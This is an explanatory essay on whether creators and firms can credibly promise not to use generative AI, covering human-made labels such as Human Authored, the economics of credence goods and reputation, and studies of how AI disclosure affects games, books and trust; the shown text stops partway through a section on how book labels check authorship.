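# Can firms credibly commit to not using generative AI in their products?

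## What does a promise not to use generative AI cover?

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound, video or code from a prompt or other input. As it spread through publishing, music, film and games, some makers began to advertise that they had not used it. They put a line in a film's closing credits, a stamp on a novel's back cover, or a statement on a game's store page. Each of these is a *no-AI promise*, a public statement that the maker did not use generative AI, or will not use it, in a product or in a named part of one.

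Labels for products made without generative AI have multiplied faster than agreement on what they mean. BBC News found at least eight competing initiatives, with wordings like "Proudly Human", according to PetaPixel's *The Race to Find a Universal ‘No AI’ Logo is On* (2026). Amna Khan, a consumer expert at Manchester Metropolitan University, told the BBC that the rival definitions of "human-made" confuse buyers. More labels have appeared since then, in March 2026. The promises differ more than the logos suggest, so it helps to establish what firms have promised before asking whether they keep those promises.

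### Promises, disclosures and who vouches for them

The opposite of a no-AI promise is an *AI disclosure*, in which the maker states that it did use generative AI, and sometimes how and where. Rules set by lawmakers and platforms mostly concern disclosures. A European Union duty to label AI content took effect on 2 August 2026 (Rudl, 2026, *Was die neuen KI-Labels bringen und was nicht*), and the games shop Steam also has a disclosure rule.

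A promise not to use generative AI is useful even where AI content is usually labelled, because a missing label can also mean that the maker forgot or lied. People do seem to take a missing label as a sign of human work. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) summarises earlier experiments with credibility warnings, in which putting a warning on only some items made the others seem more credible, even after the experimenters explained their labelling policy. The Authors Guild, the American writers' organisation behind the Human Authored label, would rather see AI books labelled and has lobbied since 2023 for a law requiring this. According to its *Human Authored FAQ*, it offers the human label in the meantime because members wanted a way to set their books apart.

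An admission of AI use also deserves more trust than a promise not to use it. Admitting to AI use tends to hurt the maker, so few people have a motive to do it falsely. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, review studies in which audiences rated AI-assisted art and writing as less authentic or less valuable, and they note that many artists keep quiet about their AI use for that reason. Makers do have a motive to promise falsely that they use no AI, because everyone who makes the promise, honest or not, receives whatever premium buyers pay for human work.

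So it matters who vouches for the statement. Under *self-certification*, the maker signs a declaration that it kept the rule, and nobody inspects the work before the label goes on. Under *third-party certification*, another body examines evidence before or after granting the label. Either arrangement can use a *certification mark*, a trademark that others may use only if their goods meet the owner's published standard. Human Authored is a certification mark that relies on self-certification. The Canadian label of the same name, which opened in November 2026, also relies on self-certification. In *What “Human Authored” Means… to Humans* (2026), on the newsletter The Book (and Bird) Room, one of the people who built the Canadian scheme wrote that the declaration "is not about proof. It's about a promise."

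Others want independently run certification. A guest article in Hypebot, *'Human-First' Needs More Than Just a Checkbox* (2026), argued that music labels of this kind need it, and Books By People's *Defending Organic Literature in an AI World* offers publishers and authors certification by an outside body. Verification described as independent may not be fully so, though. In November 2026 Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, announced that it was believed to be the first news outlet independently verified as human-made. The certificate comes from a system backed by Press Gazette's own joint venture with a company named Flip-Pay (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Press Gazette says it may be first verified ‘human-made’ news outlet*), so the outlet has a stake in its verifier.

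### Why the buyer cannot tell

Economists sort a product's qualities by when a buyer can discover them. A buyer can see a coat's colour before purchase and can learn whether it keeps the rain out by wearing it, but wearing it will never reveal whether the sheep behind the wool lived decently. Michael Darby and Edi Karni called this last kind a credence quality, and goods that people buy for such qualities are *credence goods*. *Contesting fake news* (2025) uses a narrower term that fits here, "label credence goods", for products with attributes that "remain undetected even after consumption".

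A novel written without AI is a good of this kind. A reader who finishes it still doesn't know how the author wrote it, and enjoying it may make them guess wrong. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, the works people like tend to be the ones they credit to people, whatever the real source. Customers will leave a firm that sells leaky coats without an inspector's help, but a firm that skillfully breaks a no-AI promise keeps its customers until somebody finds out another way.

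Buyers of such goods can rely on the producer's word, but they generally trust an independent third party more, according to Cathy Wessells, quoted in *Trademark Search, Artificial Intelligence and the Role of the Private Sector* (2026). Darby and Karni also predicted that formal certifiers would appear when the gap between claimed and verifiable quality is large, the market is big enough to cover the fixed costs of certifying, and buyers can coordinate. McGurk and Khachaturov (2026), in *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets*, argue that all three conditions now hold for human-made work. The rush of new labels fits Darby and Karni's prediction, but the prediction doesn't account for the fact that a label can appear without any verification behind it, as the two Human Authored schemes show.

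It is also hard to prove that a firm has kept its promise, a problem that organic farming and fair trade share only in part. One good piece of evidence, such as a saved chat or a stray prompt left in the printed text, can prove that somebody used AI, but proving that nobody did means accounting for the whole of production, including every person who worked on the product and every tool they used. Passing any single check therefore proves very little. Some AI systems embed a watermark, a hidden statistical signal, in what they produce, but Germani and Spitale cite attacks that erase up to 99% of such signals, and some models don't embed one. The Authors Guild does not test manuscripts because it knows of no "truly reliable way" to do so.

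Leiden Law Blog's *(A)I made it, and you should know!* argues that to prove a work was made by a human, the law would have to audit the creative process itself, and would first need firm rules about what human creativity is. According to the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, some writers deliberately add typos or mannerisms to make their work look human. This doesn't prove that a human wrote it, since anyone can ask a chatbot to include typos.

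### Four ways in which promises differ

Two honest makers can put the same promise on their products and mean different things. They may differ on which parts of the product, which stages of the work, and whose work the promise covers, and on how much AI use it allows.

Many promises not to use generative AI cover only some parts of a product. A book has a text, a cover and an index, and perhaps an audiobook, while a game has code, art, voices and a trailer. Eighteen German-language children's publishers, including Ravensburger and dtv, introduced a joint label at the Frankfurt Book Fair in October 2026. Its wording, which translates as "by humans: written, designed, checked", covers the book's design and editing as well as its text (Hesse, 2026, *18 Kinderbuchverlage führen gemeinsames Anti-KI-Label ein*). VerifiedHuman, another labelling scheme, has separate standards for writers, visual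 artists, musicians and voice actors. Marketing is the easiest part to leave out, because a poster or trailer is arguably not part of the product.

The stages of development that a promise covers are harder to define. A team can use AI while collecting ideas, to make placeholders (temporary pictures or voices that it means to replace), or to make what the customer finally gets. A promise about the finished product allows AI placeholders, while a promise about how the product was made rules them out. This distinction mattered when the Indie Game Awards enforced their ban on generative AI.

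Promises differ in how much AI use they allow. Some makers promise to use none. Others allow *de minimis* use, meaning an amount so small that the rule ignores it, such as a corrected spelling. Some don't specify a limit. Tris, who offers a free badge at brainmade.org, admits to being "not sure exactly what 'too much AI' is", and trusts creator and audience to know it when they see it. That gives a dissatisfied buyer no standard to hold the maker to.

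An honest firm is most likely to break such a promise through the work of its contractors and software suppliers. *KI-Kennzeichnung für EPU und KMU* (Januschewsky, 2026) describes a craft business in Salzburg that was convinced its website had no AI images. When the owners went through the site with Januschewsky, they found three photographs in which their agency had replaced a grey sky and used generative fill to remove a site container. Nobody had thought of this as using AI. This is one anecdote, and Januschewsky sells advice on the subject, but the problem is general. A firm can only promise on behalf of its contractors if it knows what they do, and on behalf of its software suppliers if it knows which features now use a generative model.

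### The Authors Guild's rule, line by line

Few labels come with rules as detailed as the Guild's. An author who wants the mark attests that the book contains no AI-generated text beyond a de minimis amount. The FAQ then goes through particular uses:

| Use of AI | The Guild's answer | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar check | Allowed | Word-level corrections are de minimis |
| Outlining and brainstorming | Allowed "only at a very high level" | Must be preparatory, with no AI text in the book |
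| Rewriting full sentences | Not allowed | More than de minimis |
| Cover art | Not allowed | Outside the certified text, but against the "spirit" of the scheme |
| Title | Allowed | The mark covers only the body of the work |
| Table of contents, index | Allowed | The mark covers only the body of the work |

Most of these rules make sense because the Guild follows the guidance of the US Copyright Office, which requires applicants to exclude AI text from a copyright claim if it is more than de minimis. Copyright law does not protect short phrases such as titles, so a chatbot may write the title of a Human Authored book. This exception fits copyright law, but it is a little odd in a promise to readers, because the title is the one piece of text every buyer has read.

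The Guild's rule on editing depends on what a tool did to the text and does not ban any product. A book stays eligible if the software only corrects errors, but not if it adds text or appreciably changes it. The same program can therefore leave one manuscript eligible and disqualify another, depending on which suggestions the author accepted, and it will rarely be clear from the finished pages which suggestions those were.

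Cover art is an exception. The FAQ does not allow AI-made covers, even though they lie outside the certified text, and it cites the programme's spirit and its usage guidelines. But the Authors Guild's *Human Authored Usage Guidelines* deal with the mark's placement, size and contrast and do not mention AI-made covers. An author who put the mark only on the copyright page of a book with an AI-made cover could reasonably argue that they had kept the written rule. Translations and audiobook narrations need their own certificates, so the mark on a novel does not apply to them.

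The rule on outlining has caused the most trouble. When the scheme started in early 2025, the Guild listed "brainstorming or research" among the trivial uses it would overlook, as Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) reported. By the time the Guild opened the scheme to non-members, the terms also allowed outlining, and Lit Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books* called these exceptions "a little disappointing". Authors complained too, as the Guild acknowledged in its *Clarifications Regarding the Human Authored Certification Terms*. Under the current, much narrower FAQ, using AI to develop characters and plot is outside the spirit of Human Authored, even if no AI text ends up in the book.

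That is probably an improvement, but the name on the cover did not change. Certificates do not expire, and holders of the old logo may keep using it. A reader comparing two Human Authored novels cannot tell whether their authors agreed to the same terms.

### A film credit, a composer's declaration and one novelist

The closing credits of the horror film *Heretic* promise only that "No Generative AI was used in the making of this film". In The A.V. Club's *Heretic directors say A24 supported their anti-generative AI position*, Bryan Woods, who directed the film with Scott Beck, concedes that nobody would watch it and suspect AI, and explains that they wanted people to start talking about the subject. According to the same article, the studio, A24, had got into trouble earlier in the year for using AI in posters for another of its films, *Civil War*. The credit on *Heretic* would not obviously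 rule out such a poster, since a poster is not part of "the making of this film".

Read literally, the credit rules out any use of generative AI. It has no exception for minor uses and no list of permitted tools, and "the making" covers every stage from first idea to final mix and everyone who worked on the film. Nobody can have meant it that literally, but the wording gives no way to decide whether, for example, an assistant in the production office could have a chatbot polish an email to a caterer. The credit is therefore the broadest of these promises and also the hardest to hold anyone to.

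*Made by Humans*, by the composer Lera Auerbach, is a declaration and a mark for work "conceived, developed, and brought into being by human beings". In any medium, the work's "language, music, images, forms, structures, and meanings" must all have come from human thought, choice and labour. The promise covers only this expressive content, so using AI to write an email to a caterer would not break it. Prompting a machine and then selecting or editing the output does not qualify as human work. Technical tools are allowed for jobs like recording, notation, typesetting, spell-checking and colour correction, as long as they neither originate the content nor materially reshape it.

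A novelist who asks a chatbot for plot ideas, picks one, builds her book on it and writes every sentence herself could not truthfully make Auerbach's declaration, because a plot is a structure and hers did not arise from human thought alone. She also could not use the *Heretic* wording, with "book" in place of "film", since choosing a plot is surely part of making a novel.

It is hard to say under the Guild's rule. Her book contains no AI-generated text, so she can truthfully sign the statement about text. If she took only "a heist in a lighthouse" from the chatbot, that looks like brainstorming at a very high level. If she also took the betrayal, the twist and the order of the chapters, she has used AI to develop the plot, which is outside the spirit of the mark according to the FAQ. It is unclear whether that would breach her licence or only go against the Guild's wishes, because the FAQ's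 definition still "looks at the text only".

The novelist would qualify more easily in Canada. The Writers' Union of Canada's *Human Authored Program* lists "research, brainstorming, or outlining" among the acceptable uses of AI and sets no condition about the level or spirit of that use. The British scheme, run by the Society of Authors, also permits brainstorming and research, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. The Society created its version in partnership with the Guild, and the Canadian union describes Human Authored as one labelling programme for three countries. The same novel, written in the same way, therefore plainly qualifies with one national body and may fall short with another, even though the label on the cover would have the same wording.

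The two strict promises also differ from each other. If she dislikes everything the chatbot suggests and invents her own plot, she could then use Auerbach's mark, because nothing from the chatbot is in the book. She still could not use the *Heretic* sentence if it is taken literally.

### Would a scale be better than a yes or no?

Cases like this one are why some researchers want to drop the binary label. In PetaPixel's account of the BBC survey, AI researcher Sasha Luccioni says AI use is a spectrum, which a with-or-without label cannot describe. Germani and Spitale reach the same conclusion through examples. In one, an artist tries out concepts with an image generator, then paints over the prints by hand. In another, a newsroom uses AI to transcribe interviews and suggest headlines, and editors rewrite and check everything. Because neither "AI-generated" nor "human-made" describes the result,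 Germani and Spitale would have makers state briefly what AI did and who checked it.

*The Reported Engagement with AI Level (REAL) Rating* (Goumiri, Cortez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposes what is probably the most developed scale, modeled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars. Level 0 means no AI tools were used. Level 1 covers automatic refinement like spell-check or audio cleanup, and Level 2 covers brainstorming and outlines, with a human writing the final version. Level 3 covers work that includes some generated material in a peripheral role. Level 4 means AI contributed on the scale of a co-author, and Level 5 means the work was generated entirely from prompts, even if it was edited afterward. The maker rates text, sound and visuals separately, and the highest level becomes the overall rating. For example, a game with human-written code, human-made 3D models and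 AI background music gets a 4.

The novelist is clearly Level 2, and readers who care about plots and readers who care only about sentences can each decide whether that matters to them. This is more informative than the Guild's "spirit". The rule about the highest level loses some of that information, because a buyer can't tell from a Level 4 rating whether AI wrote the music or half the script.

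Defenders of the yes-or-no label can reasonably reply that the spectrum argument conflates AI in general with generative AI. Noise reduction, autofocus and old-fashioned spell-checkers are "AI" in some loose sense, and a promise to avoid all of them would be impractical. A promise to avoid software that writes, draws or composes is much narrower. human-made.it, which gives out free badges, allows grammar tools and non-generative editing but not generative AI. Auerbach draws a similar line. Goumiri and colleagues themselves complain that the public confuses noise reduction with chatbots, and a label that names *generative* AI is one remedy for that confusion.

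Buyers may also prefer a single line between products made with no AI and products made with any. McGurk and Khachaturov cite experiments by Mandel and Imas, who had people bid for artworks in auctions where the best strategy was to bid what the work was worth to them. People bid less for art they believed involved AI, and even a minimal amount of AI lowered bids disproportionately. If people experience human origin as all-or-nothing, the step from 0 to 1 on a scale of AI use gives them much of the information they want. McGurk and Khachaturov still do not favour a strict binary. They judge mixed work by whether human judgment or authorship is part of what the customer is paying for.

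A ban on generative AI now covers more than it used to, because the everyday tools it was supposed to spare have become partly generative. The Canadian union's list of acceptable uses, for example, includes "GenAI-powered tools like word processing, spelling, and grammar checks". A ban with no exceptions would catch authors who had only left the default settings on. The workable yes-or-no rules therefore all allow some use, which makes each one a cutoff on a scale. The Guild's cutoff is somewhere around Level 2 on the REAL scale. Goumiri and colleagues put asking a chatbot to "lightly edit" a paragraph for clarity and conciseness at Level 3, and if the chatbot rewrites whole sentences, the author also loses the Guild's mark.

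A scale also doesn't make cheating any harder. REAL ratings are self-reported, as their inventors say openly, and a liar can use a scale to admit to a little AI use, which a plain denial doesn't allow. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a study of crediting AI use in social media posts, describes how an uploader could gain credibility by admitting to removing a minor object from a picture that was in fact fully generated. Carelessness also led to false labels in the study, where one participant ticked "audio cleanup" for three posts that contained only images. Every boundary on a scale adds a claim that somebody would have to check, and each one raises the same difficulty of proving a negative.

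Austrian publishers rejected an AI-free sticker as unworkable and instead adopted a model contract that requires disclosure of AI use, according to the news item *Writers' Union of Canada opens Human Authored book labels* (2026). Its publisher, Entangled Text, sells AI writing tools and so has a commercial interest in the issue.

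## When does it pay a firm to keep the promise?

The credibility of a promise not to use generative AI depends on the maker's reasons for keeping it. Some makers keep it out of conviction, but buyers can't tell them from the rest, so we also need to know when a firm that cared only about money would keep its word. Economists worked out most of the answer decades ago when writing about used cars, repairs and branded goods.

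### Why anyone believes a seller

George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes what happens when buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. Suppose readers would pay 20 dollars for a novel they knew a person had written and 10 for one from a chatbot, and suppose half the novels with a human-made badge were written by people. A reader who can't tell which half will pay about 15. If it costs a human author 16 dollars a copy to write and sell a novel, the honest authors lose money and give up. The share of badged novels written by people then falls, and the price falls towards 10. Readers end up with no human-written novels, even though they would have paid more than the novels cost to write and sell.

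The badge is useless in this story because a liar can print it as cheaply as anyone else. Economists call a statement that anyone can make for free, whether or not it is true, *cheap talk*. A *costly signal*, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's work on education in the 1970s, is an action that is less of a burden for honest people than for liars. Charging for the badge would not make it a costly signal, since everyone would pay the same fee. Letting a film crew into the art department for a year might be one, because a studio full of illustrators would only have to put up with the cameras, while a studio with no illustrators would have to hire people to pose as them.

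Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler described another solution in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981). In their account, a firm delivers good quality if customers pay it more than its costs and permanently stop buying from it once it cheats them. The price premium then works like a deposit that the firm forfeits by cheating. Klein and Leffler also explained why firms spend money on logos and handsome shop fronts. A firm can't recover that money if it loses its reputation, so customers can reasonably take the spending as a sign that the firm has something to lose.

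With many goods, customers find out about bad quality after they buy, but buyers of credence goods, such as car repairs, may never do so. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973), Darby and Karni conclude that some fraud in such goods survives competition because eliminating the last of it would cost more than it is worth. A firm that promises not to use AI may have a premium to lose, but the chance that cheating will cost it that premium is well below 100%.

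### The condition for honesty

Five quantities decide whether cheating pays:

- *s* is what the firm saves each year by secretly using AI.
- *p* is the chance that somebody catches it that year.
- *F* is the penalty if that happens, such as a fine or refunds.
- *π* is the extra profit the label brings each year, which the firm loses for good once somebody catches it.
- *δ* is the discount factor, or what a dollar of next year's profit is worth today. At δ = 0.9 it is worth 90 cents.

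A firm that cheats for a year gains s. With probability p it pays F and also loses π in every later year. Those lost profits are worth δπ + δ²π + δ³π and so on, which adds up to δπ/(1 − δ). Honesty therefore pays if

p × (F + δπ/(1 − δ)) ≥ s.

The same inequality settles whether it pays to cheat every year until somebody notices, so long-term cheats don't need a separate formula.

Suppose a firm could save 100,000 a year by secretly using AI, its label is worth 50,000 a year, and δ is 0.9. The future value of the label is 0.9 × 50,000 / 0.1, or 450,000. Without a penalty, keeping the promise pays only if p is at least 100,000/450,000, or about 22%. With a penalty of one million, the firm stands to lose 1.45 million, so a p of about 7% is enough.

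The size of π depends on what a firm would do after being exposed. It can use AI openly instead of going back to paying illustrators, which saves it 100,000 a year. The label must then bring in 150,000 a year for π to be 50,000. If the label brought in less than 100,000, it would not be worth keeping honestly.

Cheaper or better AI therefore weakens the incentive to keep the promise in two ways. It raises s, the reward for cheating, and it lowers π, because the honest firm gives up a larger saving. If the saving in the example grows by a fifth, to 120,000, π drops to 30,000 and the chance of detection needed to keep the firm honest doubles.

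| Case | Lowest p that keeps the firm honest, no penalty | Same, with a penalty of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| s = 100,000, π = 50,000, δ = 0.9 | 22% | 7% |
| Cheaper AI: s = 120,000, π = 30,000 | 44% | 9% |
| Weak label: π = 10,000 | No p is high enough | 9% |
| Firm likely to close soon: δ = 0.5 | No p is high enough | 10% |
| One-off seller: δ = 0 | No p is high enough | 10% |

Reputation alone makes keeping the promise worthwhile for the firm only in the first two rows. A large penalty does so in every row, almost regardless of how long the firm expects to last, provided that somebody imposes the penalty and the firm can pay it.

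False accusations weaken the incentive, because an honest firm that expects to lose its label anyway has less reason to protect it. If an honest firm in the first row has a 5% chance each year of losing its label to a false accusation, the chance of catching a real cheat has to rise from 22% to about 37% to preserve the incentive. The formula assumes that somebody at the firm decides to cheat, so it doesn't cover the Salzburg business whose agency used generative fill without telling it, though a firm with more to lose has more reason to question its agency.

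### One-off sellers and shared labels

Many sellers of creative work are close to the bottom row of that table. *Three years of AI on Steam*, a blog post by fragwyz, covers all 53,597 games released on Steam between July 2023 and July 2026. About 28% had no reviews, which suggests almost no sales, and the median game with reviews had earned an estimated $300. The estimate assumes 30 full-price sales per review, so it is accurate only to an order of magnitude. Even if earnings were ten times as high, most developers would have no reputation worth protecting and would be unable to pay a large fine. An established studio that has a back catalogue and another game to sell can make a much more believable promise.

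A shared label can give newcomers a reputation they have not had time to earn, but a member that breaks the promise can damage that reputation for everyone. Suppose 100 publishers share a label worth 50,000 a year to each, and one exposed breach makes it worth 2% less to all of them. The other 99 publishers lose 1,000 a year each, or 99,000 in total, and the cheat has no financial reason to care about their losses. If the public remembers the scandal but forgets which publisher caused it, the cheat loses little too.

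Policing a label also creates a free-rider problem, since every member gains when somebody else pays for inspections. The label's owner is the obvious one to pay, because its whole business depends on the label's reputation. This arrangement is hardest to apply to free badges like human-made.it, because they bring in no fees to pay an inspector and a maker who loses the badge loses nothing it paid for.

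### What does an AI disclosure cost a game?

How much detection a promise needs depends heavily on π, and the most data on π comes from Steam. Valve, which runs Steam, has required developers to disclose AI-generated content since January 2024, so researchers can compare games with an AI disclosure to games without one. Developers who disclose nothing haven't promised to avoid AI, so the comparison measures what developers lose by disclosing AI use and is only indirect evidence of what they would gain from a no-AI label.

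The biggest estimate comes from the analytics company Game Oracle. In *AI in Games*, Burton (2025) used reviews in the first month after release as a stand-in for sales, which Steam doesn't publish. Of the 9,879 paid games from 2025 in the sample, 17.9% disclosed AI use. Those games averaged 4 reviews in that month, compared with 7 for the others, according to Notebookcheck. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reported that the gap widened to about 53% when Burton adjusted for publisher, developer experience and type of game. The loss was worst for accomplished developers, and AI made no difference for low-quality games.

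Burton calculated that an unmeasured factor could fully explain the gap only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and also cut reviews by 22%. A very small art budget could plausibly do both. In fragwyz's data, games with AI disclosures reach 100 reviews at about 55% of the rate of other games launched in the same month. This is close to Burton's result, but a small art budget could also explain it, and fragwyz didn't adjust for publisher or experience.

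In *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games*, Bazzaz and Cooper (2026) collected 508,192 English-language reviews from players who had bought or downloaded the games they reviewed. They compared games with AI disclosures to games that players had tagged as procedurally generated, meaning that an older kind of algorithm builds the levels or maps from rules. Reviewers recommended the AI games 68.4% of the time and the procedural games 86.3% of the time. After controls for price, early-access status and time played, the odds of a recommendation were still 37% lower for the AI games. But procedural games are an established and well-liked category, so they are probably a tougher comparison than ordinary games would be.

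The gap also varies by type of game. Among paid games, which matter most for π, it shrinks to 8 points (78.9% against 86.9%), and in adventure and simulation games it nearly disappears. Only 4.7% of the reviews of AI games mention AI. Of those, 49.5% recommend the game, but leaving them out would raise the overall recommendation rate for AI games only from 68.4% to about 69.3%. Either many players dislike AI but don't mention it in their reviews, or most of the gap is due to other features of these games.

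Some of the reviewers who do mention AI say that they enjoyed the game but voted against it on principle. A few early votes like these could lower the ratings given by players who don't mind AI. In a working paper from the University of Warwick, Di Lizia found that Steam ratings affect both sales and later ratings. A 10% higher average rating made the next review 5.4% more likely to be positive, though a policy change later cut this to 2.8%.

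A smaller comparison is inconclusive. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, searched negative reviews for words connected with AI. The rate was 22.3% for games with AI disclosures and 17.2% for games without. The confidence interval for the difference ran from about −3 to +13 percentage points, so chance could explain it. The sample had 70 games with disclosures and only 19 without, and the word list included "lazy" and "soulless", which players were already using to criticize games long before chatbots.

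In *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, Madanamootoo and Alla (2026) reused that project's published lists of games. The median AI game had 85.9% positive reviews and the median comparison game had 97.8%. They don't attribute the gap to AI, because every comparison game scored above 80% and the group was clearly not typical. Their objection is sound, though Madanamootoo co-founded a company that makes AI tools for game developers.

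Hidden AI use makes all these numbers less reliable. Burton assumed that developers disclose truthfully, reasoning that defying Valve would be riskier than admitting to AI use. If some don't, the "no AI" group contains AI games, which could make the gap look smaller than it is. But if the developers with the most to lose are the ones who hide it, the disclosed group is left with the weaker games, which makes the gap look bigger. Games with AI disclosures do worse on Steam, but nobody has yet separated the effect of the disclosure from the effects of other differences between these games and the rest.

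### Do people pay for what they say they prefer?

Experiments avoid this problem by showing everyone the same work and changing only what they hear about its origin. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the author Jason Brown. Half learned that ChatGPT wrote it, and the other half were left to assume that Brown did. The story broke off in the middle, and the readers stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to read the ending. A random draw then set the required amount, so it was in their interest to answer truthfully.

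Readers who thought the story was AI-written rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, especially for authenticity and literary merit. But the money they offered for the ending differed by only 0.2 cents (1.1%), and the time they were willing to work differed by 1.7%. Neither difference was statistically significant. About 37% of the participants said they would pay more for human writing, but they did not offer more when given the choice.

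That is discouraging for anyone hoping to make a living from a human-made label, but the setting probably makes the premium look smaller than it is. A reader halfway through a story wants to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, whereas a bookshop customer decides whether to buy before starting to read. The participants also chose in private, and some people may buy human work partly to be seen doing so. In the art auctions by Mandel and Imas, people did bid less when they believed AI was involved. A premium probably exists for some works and some buyers, and opinion surveys probably overstate it.

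Experiments on informational text also find that labels change opinions more easily than behaviour. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) used a representative sample of British adults and found that labels had little effect beyond lowering perceived accuracy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy such as paying student athletes. Some were told that an AI wrote it, some that a human expert did, and the rest were told nothing about the author. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the message persuaded people, how accurate they judged it or whether they would share it. People may well care less about who wrote a policy argument than about who wrote a novel.

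People also tend to assume that humans made the unlabelled works they like, which limits what a no-AI label can add. *Beauty Is Human* recorded no purchases, but if buyers make the same assumption when spending money, a firm that says nothing earns part of the premium for human-made work, so π is smaller than the penalty for admitting AI use.

These results differ enough to change the answer. Take a studio with sales of one million a year that could save 100,000 a year with AI, again with δ at 0.9 and no penalty. If exposure cut its sales by 53%, the most pessimistic reading of Burton's figure, it would lose 530,000 a year and save 100,000 by using AI openly. A 3% chance of detection would then be enough to make the promise worth keeping. If exposure cut its sales by 1%, close to the difference in Abel and Johnson's experiment, it would lose 10,000 and save 100,000, and even certain detection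 would not make the promise worth keeping.

### Why a firm that slips may keep quiet

A penalty for admitting AI use raises π for firms that have kept their promise, because it makes human work more valuable by comparison. It also makes admission more damaging for a firm that has already used AI.

*The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) measured how disclosing AI use affects trust. It reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. Supervisors, professors, analysts, creative workers and others lost trust when they disclosed that they had used AI for a task, whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The loss was smaller, but still present, among evaluators who liked technology. People lost even more trust when someone else revealed their AI use. The experiments measured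 trust in people, not product sales, and Schilke and Reimann don't know whether the penalty will fade as AI use becomes ordinary.

A firm that discloses its use of AI takes a smaller loss for certain, while a firm that hides it takes a larger loss only if it is exposed. If exposure costs twice as much as disclosure, hiding is the better bet whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Disclosure makes financial sense only if exposure is likely or much more expensive, and neither may be true for a work that shows no trace of AI.

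*When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (Wu, Zhang and Mehra, 2026) models this choice more fully, on a platform like YouTube. Viewers value content less if it has an AI label, creators decide whether to disclose, and the platform catches some of those who don't. A disclosure rule benefits the platform only when AI content is moderately valuable and moderately cheaper to make. As AI improves, the platform's most profitable policy moves from strict deterrence to partial checks and then to no enforcement. Creators as a group earn less under the disclosure rule, even when it benefits the platform. The model is about disclosure, but it suggests that platforms may lose interest in policing no-AI promises just when breaking them saves the most money.

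Writers have other reasons not to disclose their use of AI. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) points out that admitting to AI involvement can weaken an author's claim to copyright, and so to income from the book. Writers also see less need for disclosure than readers do. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, put hypothetical cases to 727 people. When the writer had let the AI take the lead, people judging as readers thought disclosure more necessary than in other cases, while people judging as writers thought it less necessary.

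Fear of blame doesn't fully explain who discloses AI use, though. *AI and the research assistant* (2026), a study of economics working papers, starts from the idea that disclosure harms each author less when a paper has several, because readers can't tell which of them used the tool. Teams should then disclose more often than solo authors, but in the raw data solo authors disclosed more often. The evidence is thin, and a paper without a statement may still have involved AI, but habit or conscience may also influence who discloses.

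A partial admission can be the worst option. Bazzaz and Cooper found players comparing developers' AI statements with the game and with archived copies of the store page, and treating any mismatch as an attempt to deceive. Developers with more at stake seem to choose their words carefully. In fragwyz's sample, 59% of successful AI games had disclosures that played down the AI's role with words such as "assist", compared with 41% of flops.

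Suppose a studio that has promised not to use AI learns, a month before release, that a contractor generated one background texture. It can replace the texture and say nothing, or disclose what happened and risk losing the label, drawing protest votes and raising suspicion that it used AI elsewhere. If the label's owner and the public treat one generated texture the same as a fully generated game, the studio gains nothing by disclosing early. If it has decided to keep quiet, it also has little more to lose by using AI for the other textures.

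## How do publishers and book labels check that people wrote a book?

A firm has less reason to break a promise if it is likely to get caught. For books, that likelihood depends first on what a label's owner checks before granting the label. The three national schemes called Human Authored rely on a signed declaration, and the American one also checks the author's identity. Two other schemes involve further checks. *My Concerns About the Authors Guild Human Authored Certification*, by the publishing commentator Jane Friedman, describes one of them, Verify My Writing, which runs the manuscript through an AI detector, a classifier that estimates from the finished text whether AI wrote it. The other, Books By People, asks how the author wrote the book.

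| Label | Who joins or pays | What they submit | What the label's owner relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Authored, Canada | Members of the Writers' Union | Declaration, book details, cover image | The declaration |
| Human Authored, UK | Members of the Society of Authors | Signed declaration | The declaration |
| Human Authored, US | Free for Authors Guild members, $10 per title for others | Signed licence, book details, proof of identity from non-members | The licence and the author's identity |
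| Verify My Writing | The writer | The manuscript | A detector's score |
| Books By People | Publishers, as members | Questionnaire, account of the writing, manuscript history | A short review of each title |

### Labels that rely on a signature

The Writers' Union of Canada doesn't ask for the manuscript. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, the union "cannot give individual advice on whether a work meets the criteria", so authors have to decide borderline cases themselves, though they have the most to gain from a generous reading.

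The scheme accepts only books with a single author, published in 2020 or later. The Writers' Union of Canada chose that year because it considers earlier machine writing "exceedingly rare to non-existent". The declaration covers only the text, even in picture books, so a book with a few hundred human-written words and AI-generated illustrations would seem to qualify.

The Society of Authors launched the British version at the London Book Fair in March 2026. It too covers members' books from 2020 onwards. According to Dillon's *Human Authored* (2026), over 1,400 authors had registered more than 2,000 books by 10 September. The Society hopes to extend the scheme to illustrated works and later to non-members.

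The Authors Guild checks more, but its checks are on the author rather than the text. Non-members prove their identity through Veriff, an online identity-checking company, while members were verified when they joined. Every co-author and anthology contributor must sign separately. The Guild also limits how many new titles one person can register in a year without special permission, and it gives each title a number in a public register. By March 2026, over 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles, according to figures from the Guild's chief executive, Mary Rasenberger, reported by Lit Hub.

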